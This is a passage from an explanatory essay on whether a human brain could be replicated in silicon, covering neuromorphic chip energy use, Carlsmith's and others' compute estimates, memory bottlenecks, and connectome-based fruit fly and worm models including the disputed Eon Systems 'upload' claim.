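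Redundancy in the brain is better evidence that a model can tolerate small errors than that it can omit a whole type of signal. People with Parkinson's disease usually notice problems with movement only after many of their dopamine-producing neurons have died. The brain can therefore tolerate a considerable loss of these neurons, but it can't do without dopamine altogether. A replica might likewise work with slightly wrong levels of a chemical but fail if its builders left the chemical out.

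Chirimuuta herself cites a model that works surprisingly well without much of the brain's detail. In 2018 Anton Arkhipov and colleagues simulated 45,000 neurons in one layer of a mouse's visual cortex and compared their responses to images with recordings from living mice. When they replaced the detailed model cells with point neurons, the model still did reasonably well on many measurements, though it matched the recordings less closely. The rules for connecting the cells were critical to the match. This is evidence that a coarse model can reproduce brief visual responses, the kind of narrow ability that Cao exempts from her doubts. The evidence does not cover learning or the effects of changing chemistry.

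### How much energy neuromorphic chips use

Most neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's spikes but not its chemistry, and most are made of conventional silicon. They therefore give some idea of how close silicon can come to the brain's efficiency when it copies only the brain's electrical signaling.

IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million simple artificial neurons. In 2014 Paul Merolla and colleagues reported that it used 63 milliwatts while detecting people and vehicles in video. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The power figure Intel gives for it is a maximum, not a measurement taken during a particular task.

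| | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Power per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 1 million | 256 million | 0.063 W | about 250 picowatts |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | up to 20,000 picowatts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | at least 100 trillion | about 20 W | at most 0.2 picowatts |

By this measure, TrueNorth uses over a thousand times as much power per synapse as the brain, and Hala Point up to 100,000 times as much. But this measure doesn't adjust for how often the synapses are active. Intel says Hala Point can run its full set of neurons up to 20 times faster than a human brain.

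Energy per synaptic event is a fairer measure. Merolla and colleagues reported 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for TrueNorth, or about 22 picojoules each (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, 20 watts works out to 0.2 picojoules per event. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second, the figure is about 1.25 picojoules. The chip uses roughly 20 to 100 times as much energy per event as the brain, even though the brain's 20 watts also power learning, chemical signalling and the upkeep of its cells.

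The gap is large, but it does not make a replica infeasible. At 22 picojoules each, 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second would take about 2,200 watts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. That figure covers only the simplest kind of synapse and excludes the energy needed to send signals across a machine far larger than one chip.

Neuromorphic chips can also use much less energy than ordinary processors. In 2019 Peter Blouw and colleagues used several devices to run a small neural network that detects a spoken phrase. Intel's first Loihi chip used about 0.27 millijoules each time it ran the network, compared with about 30 for a graphics chip and 1.5 for a chip designed for low-power neural networks. However, the graphics chip processed one input at a time, and graphics chips are much more efficient when they process many together. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with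 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and reported that it used about half as much energy as a comparable model on a small graphics chip.

### Human performance on digital hardware

Chirimuuta infers that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware and would require dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or new kinds of inorganic computing. She calls a system "human-like" if it approximates the brain's own algorithms and so has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence.

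Digital systems, which lack the brain's chemistry, have since matched or exceeded most people on some very hard intellectual problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The best score on the original version of that tier was about 5% in July 2025. This does not refute Chirimuuta, because GPT-6 Astra does not approximate the brain's algorithms.

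Adaptability is closer to what she has in mind. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The score rose to 99.9% when the model ran with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the text a model can take into account. Digital hardware evidently does not prevent a system from adapting within a session. But a language model's weights, unlike a person's synapses, do not change during use, so whatever it works out is lost afterwards unless someone saves it or uses it in further training.

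Energy efficiency is harder to compare. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which would power a human brain for about 43 seconds. Many people would take longer than that to write a similar answer. However, prompts that need long chains of reasoning use far more energy.

Training widens the gap. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of graphics-chip time, at up to 700 watts per chip, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, or about 6,000 times less. But people can copy a trained model, which is the advantage of what Hinton calls immortal computation. If the copies answered 100 billion prompts, training would add only about 0.2 watt-hours to each.

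Copying divides the resources used for learning among many users only when they share the same knowledge. A machine that kept learning about one person's life or one workshop, as a brain does, would need all the resources for that learning itself.

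## How much computing power a replica would need

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. The usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a computer completes each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter, and partly because they were made to answer different questions.

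### Matching the brain's abilities or its workings

The crab's stomach circuit, described earlier, has about 30 neurons. A program that only had to produce the circuit's rhythm could switch one output per neuron on and off at set times. Checking each output 1,000 times a second would take about 30,000 operations per second. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for each neuron would take about 36 million operations per second.

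The timetable would match the circuit's behaviour under steady conditions, but it would not be an emulation and might fail when conditions change. Carlsmith suggests that a program could produce this rhythm without neuron models. He also reports Eve Marder's caution that the neurons' physical mechanisms help the circuit change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most computer models fail to capture.

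Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, by any method. He does not count consciousness or personal identity as tasks. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might use fewer. Similarly, a model that follows the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the brain's tasks gives a sufficient number of FLOP/s, which may be far more than necessary. An emulation could not use a more efficient method, because it has to follow the brain's own steps.

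Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory, that data reach the processors in time, and that someone has already created the right software.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing power needed to model the signals between cells. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarise everything else.

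Most of the signals he counts are spikes arriving at synapses. He takes the usual range for the number of synapses and, largely because of Lennie's energy calculations, a low average firing rate:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or does not. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Real synapses are more complicated, since their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds and they often fail at random. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the rise and fall alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, which brings the range for synapses to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

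The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This might seem a negligible extra cost, since the brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas a typical program updates each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second. The cost for neurons can therefore equal or exceed the cost for synapses, depending on the model:

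| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 9 × 10¹² |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model without branches | 1.2 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more detailed than the brain's tasks require. Simpler models often predict a neuron's spikes fairly well, although many of the tests used slices of tissue or artificial inputs. Artificial neural networks also perform complex tasks with very simple units. He therefore keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his range for neurons and synapses together.

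### What would raise or lower the estimate

The range applies to simulations that update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP.

Modeling computation in the dendrites could also take more computing power, though perhaps not much more. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. In a more elaborate model, ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body does the same with the ten results, for a total of 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more such branches than inputs, so under these assumptions the total could rise at most about elevenfold.

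That argument, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, compares two models that process every input at every step. But if the synapses are idle most of the time and the program still recalculates every branch each millisecond, the branches account for most of the computation. Carlsmith says adding 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could then multiply the total computation by 100 or 1,000.

The highest figure in the table comes from a network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond. Multiplying this by all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but that assumes every neuron is a large pyramidal cell, and most are tiny cells in the cerebellum. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

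A more efficient model lowers the estimate much further. Spieler and colleagues later matched the same simulated cell with a model that had about 8,000 parameters. If the model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, simulating the 16 billion cortical neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith adds that a neuron may be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a living cortical neuron's computing power directly, by teaching it to do something that a network like theirs can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. The hurricane comparison gives less reason to expect that an emulation would need little computing power, because an emulation may have to reproduce a cell's complicated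 behaviour even if the behaviour serves no purpose.

The computing power needed for learning is another large unknown. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the same research, expects it to fit within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. If a model used 100 FLOP on each synapse once a second, learning would require 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But if the model had to update several chemical variables at each synapse every millisecond, using 10 FLOP per synapse each time, it would need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

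Carlsmith accepts that neuromodulators, glia and the brain's other forms of signalling may be important, but he doubts that they add much to the computing power needed. He finds that each is slower, less spatially precise, no more common or less clearly relevant to tasks than spikes at synapses. For example, suppose a model divides the brain into 1.2 billion cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, and updates the levels of 100 chemicals in each cube ten times a second. At 10 FLOP per update, this takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or roughly 1% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

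The argument is weaker for electrical junctions because they are fast, so it works only if they are less common or less important. It would also fail if a slow signal depended on chemistry inside the cell too complex to summarise in a short formula.

Other considerations suggest a lower requirement. Counting events in a mechanism can greatly exaggerate how much it computes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second. Counting every transistor on every cycle as an operation would give 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but the chip can do only about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Much of the brain's activity may similarly go into coping with noise, or repeat what other neurons are doing. Evolution was also limited to slow cells and could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons for a lower number more convincing than the reasons for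 a higher one. However, they apply to matching the brain's abilities. They would reduce the computing power an emulation needs only if it could leave out the redundant activity and still count as following the brain's steps.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's second method starts with a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that it takes about 10⁹ calculations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does. He scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

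The scaling factor from retina to brain is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith finds that it ranges from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this factor gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It adjusts to different levels of light, anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when something expected fails to appear. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which would scale to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats these higher figures as weak evidence because the networks' designers were trying to predict spikes accurately rather than minimize computation. He is also unsure how much more computation a network would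 need to cover all of the roughly one million cells that send signals from the retina to the brain.

The visual cortex offers another starting point. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need

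10¹² / 0.001 to 10¹² / 0.0001 = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He calls the inputs "very made-up", and other values give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, so it is hard to say what share of it recognises images at any moment.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The third method tries to find an upper limit from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

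1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At 20 watts, the brain could therefore erase at most 20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second. Carlsmith also cites a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that gives 1.6 × 10²². Sandberg used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which matches the formula if the natural logarithm of 2 is replaced by the base-10 logarithm, so his higher figure may be a mistake.

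An ordinary FLOP erases information because it takes in two numbers and outputs only one. If each FLOP erased one bit, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That limit would fall to about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each erased 8 bits, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the multiplier circuits in today's chips, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

These figures would limit the brain's computation only if the brain computed in steps like ordinary FLOPs. In theory, a system can compute in reversible steps, which keep enough information to be run backwards, and erase almost none. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the brain stays far below the limit, and measurements of cells support their view. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. If the same were true of all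 the brain's processing, 20 watts would be enough for only 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second.

### Communication and Carlsmith's conclusion

A fourth method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information it moves around. Computer designers try to balance communication and computation, because processors sit idle while they wait for data. The research project AI Impacts used traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer follows links through a large random network. It counted each spike at a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power for each link they could follow per second. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

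However, engineers build supercomputers to do a great deal of arithmetic, and evolution may have balanced arithmetic and communication differently. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a graphics chip from 2017, and judged the brain's to be similar or worse. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation in detail.

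Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he gives less than a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s. These probabilities are the personal judgments of a philosopher by training. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that those who agreed to talk may have been unusually inclined toward low estimates. His estimation methods are also not independent, since most rely on the same counts of neurons and synapses.

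### Kurzweil's estimates and the cost of finer detail

Many earlier estimates also multiply the number of synapses by a rate. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation represents a spike, that rate is far too high. By Lennie's figures, an average of 13 spikes per second in every cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole body does. With Carlsmith's rates, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

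In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed at 10¹⁴ calculations per second by scaling up from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and at 10¹⁵ by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. For a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse, which raised the estimate to 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

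Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates are for emulating the brain at different levels of detail. For scale, El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, can perform about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The last column is calculated as if it ran at full speed and had enough memory.

| What the model includes | FLOP/s in real time | Time El Capitan would need per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | under a millisecond |
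| Spiking point neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0.6 seconds |
| Neurons with branches | 10²² | 1.6 hours |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 67 days |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 18 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ years |

The levels of detail that most experts at the 2007 workshop considered sufficient would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The molecular simulation would take over ten million times the age of the universe for each simulated second, so it is impossible in practice however cheap computers become.

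Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is 1,000 times Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, although both include every neuron and synapse. Most of the gap comes from how often the synapses are updated. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times per second requires 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, even at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith notes that this figure is inconsistent with the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, which would allow 10 FLOP per update and give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

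### From mouse neurons to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron, including its synapses. They worked with two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. If human neurons cost the same, 86 billion of them would need:

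- 0.3 to 4 million × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s;
- 15 to 30 kilobytes × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

This is an extrapolation from mouse cells, and the human figures could be higher. In the samples of cortex described earlier, human neurons had about twice as many synapses as mouse neurons. If the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory would provide 13 to 26 bytes for each, enough to store its target, its strength and a few changing values. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the same memory would provide at most 2.6 bytes for each, too few to record the target.

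The low FLOP/s figures also assume that the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive. If it updated them at every time step instead, a neuron with 5,000 synapses would need 50 million updates a second at the usual step of 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would increase the computation needed by several orders of magnitude, and that simulating a human brain would then take a computing cluster close in size to the world's largest.

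Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term learning. According to the paper, a fully realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Existing computers are fast enough to do the arithmetic in these estimates. In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars to develop, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip can do a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, twice Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain. The original 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster could in principle do about 10²⁰.

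Memory is much scarcer than processing power. A Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes. At full speed, about 12 to 150 of these chips could do the arithmetic for a human brain at the mouse-based rates, but holding 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and most of their processing capacity would sit idle.

Moving the data is harder still. A Blackwell Ultra reads about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading all 288 gigabytes once takes 36 milliseconds. A simulation that updated every stored value every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time would therefore run at least 360 times slower than a real brain, however fast the arithmetic. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive avoids most of this reading, but the values for each spike are scattered around the memory, and chips read scattered values much less efficiently than continuous blocks. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons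 also gain less from this approach because their voltages and ion channels change all the time.

Spikes also have to travel between chips. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second and each spike has to reach 100 chips, the machine must deliver 8.6 trillion messages a second, most of them within a few milliseconds. Placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip would reduce the traffic, since most of the brain's wiring is local.

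Better chips may not solve the problem soon, because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, hardware's peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 59,000, memory speed by about 110 and link speed by about 29.

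Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator had about 0.24 bytes of memory for every FLOP/s, whereas El Capitan has 0.003. By the mouse-based estimates, a replica would need 0.0075 to 0.05. The whole model could still fit in El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes, but it would fill up to half of that memory while using at most a fifth of the machine's arithmetic speed.

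Programmers can sometimes save memory by recalculating data instead of storing it. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the synaptic strengths in a brain-sized simulation, so his program regenerated the connections at every step. This works if a formula generates the wiring, but a copy of a particular brain would have to store connections that follow no known formula.

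### Thirty years of computation

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Developers have already used much more than that to train a single AI model. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly 40 times the brain's total. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is one of the largest published, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 500 times the brain's total.

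The comparison depends on the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a brain would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 years, and Grok 4's training still used about five times as much. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the brain's total would be about 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 2,000 times Grok 4's.

Even if the brain's total computation is as low as 10²⁴, exceeding it does not produce a replica. Language models are trained without a map of anyone's neurons, and more training would not reveal how a particular brain is connected.

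The two totals also measure different things. A brain starts life with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ FLOP figure leaves out the computation that process would have required. An artificial network usually starts from random weights and has to learn everything in training, which takes far more computation than using the finished network. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

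A replica made by copying an adult brain would not have to repeat those 30 years, because the copied wiring and synaptic strengths would already contain what the person had learned. Its builders would need measurements of that brain, and computing power to adjust the model until it behaved like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate for this fitting stage, because the computing power needed varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

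## What existing computer models of brains have shown

Computer models of brains differ greatly in how much of a real brain they reproduce. Some use a map of an animal's synapses. Others have as many neurons as a human brain, but a program generated their wiring from averages. Models of the fruit fly brain have come closest to a replica, because researchers traced the wiring in real flies and tested the models' predictions on living ones.

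### A fruit fly's brain built from its wiring

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation of 127,400 of these neurons. The images show which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Software had also used the images to predict which transmitter each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the cells it connects to.

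The researchers took the model's other properties from earlier studies or assumed them. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV and stays silent until something activates it. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and set it at 0.275 mV. One spike at one synapse raises the neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, because the synapse's signal fades over 5 milliseconds while the membrane takes about 20 milliseconds to respond. A neuron at rest therefore fires only if about 160 of its synapses are active together.

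When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The result therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just the size of the network.

They then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to activate one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four made the fly extend it. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But because only 14 types had an effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 predictions tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the 106 in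 this experiment.

Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not completely stop it on strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, by 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons account for the difference, but nobody has yet tested their role in the fly.

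The model missed the roles of two types of neuron. One type, called Phantom, seems to promote feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model could not show this because that cell was already silent in the simulation. The other type is called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, the flies fed less, which suggests that its effect depends on chemicals that the model leaves out.

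The model also omits electrical junctions, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger. All its neurons have the same properties, so it lacks the diversity of cell types that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a minimal brain emulation. The model is good evidence that wiring largely determines some fast reflexes, but it was not used to test whether a whole fly could live under its control.

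### Filling gaps in the map by training

A connectome doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each type of synapse is. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) estimated these missing values by training a model on a task the real circuit performs. The model covered 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

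The fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, so the researchers repeated one local wiring pattern across 721 columns. They also assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties. This left only 734 numbers to find. They fed video into the model and adjusted those numbers until a small additional network could compute the motion in the video from the model's activity. They did not use recordings from flies to train the model.

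The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases, and others when it decreases. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the single best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted which two families of neurons detect the direction of movement.

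Versions with random values instead of trained ones still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but they predicted direction poorly. The preference for light or dark therefore seems to follow mostly from the wiring and from which synapses excite or inhibit, while the response to direction seems to depend also on how fast and how strongly the cells respond. Models trained on the same task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted the recordings poorly.

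This method requires a known task to train the model on. Researchers already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but for many parts of a human brain, nobody could specify the task precisely enough.

### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. It had connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulated fly body called NeuroMechFly v2. EPFL, the Swiss university that developed the body, reports that its simulated fly can follow a moving object and find the source of a smell while avoiding obstacles.

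The post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how Eon connected the brain model to the virtual body. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program then reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon chose by hand and translates it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". The wiring may help select the action, but controllers trained beforehand determine how the six legs move.

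Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed a behavioural accuracy of 91%, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The figure matches the share of predictions that held in Shiu's study, which tested the brain model without a body, so it does not show that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

Specialists mostly rejected the word "uploaded". Two neuroscientists, Shahab Bakhtiari and Alexander Bates, said Eon had published too little detail to support its claim. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, wrote that he had warned it not to make the claim without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies called for agreed criteria of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. At the time of the announcement,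 Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with an experiment in which her team connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained it until it could control the body. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes the resulting animal, which has a worm's brain and a fly's body. If a network based on another animal's brain can be trained to move a body convincingly, convincing movement is weak evidence that a model has the right brain. Eon did not train its connectome in this way, but its pre-trained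 controllers raise a similar problem. Shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, would show how much of the virtual fly's behaviour depends on it.

A newer map could make the hand-picked commands unnecessary. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a connectome of over 166,000 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Within weeks of the connectome's release, hobbyists had connected it to video games and robots. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it works on only one track and makes little use of what the fly sees.

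### Why the worm is still unfinished

The worm *C. elegans* has far fewer neurons than the fly, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Yet no one has built a model that reproduces its full range of behaviour. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which started in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in its main simulation the nervous system sends signals to the body and receives no sensory feedback.

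BAAIWorm, published in 2024, does include feedback. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical source. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the developers fitted the model to these recordings, the match is only weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

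Researchers assembled the original map from parts of several animals, and 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses but not their strengths, and scientists have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. The signalling experiments on worms described earlier revealed chemicals that travel outside synapses, but existing simulations leave these out.

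Recordings could supply some of the missing values, but for decades no one could make them on this scale. A worm's body bends as it crawls, which makes individual cells hard to follow under a microscope. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head of some 60 moving worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at fewer than two images per second. No dataset yet covers 90% of the worm's neurons.

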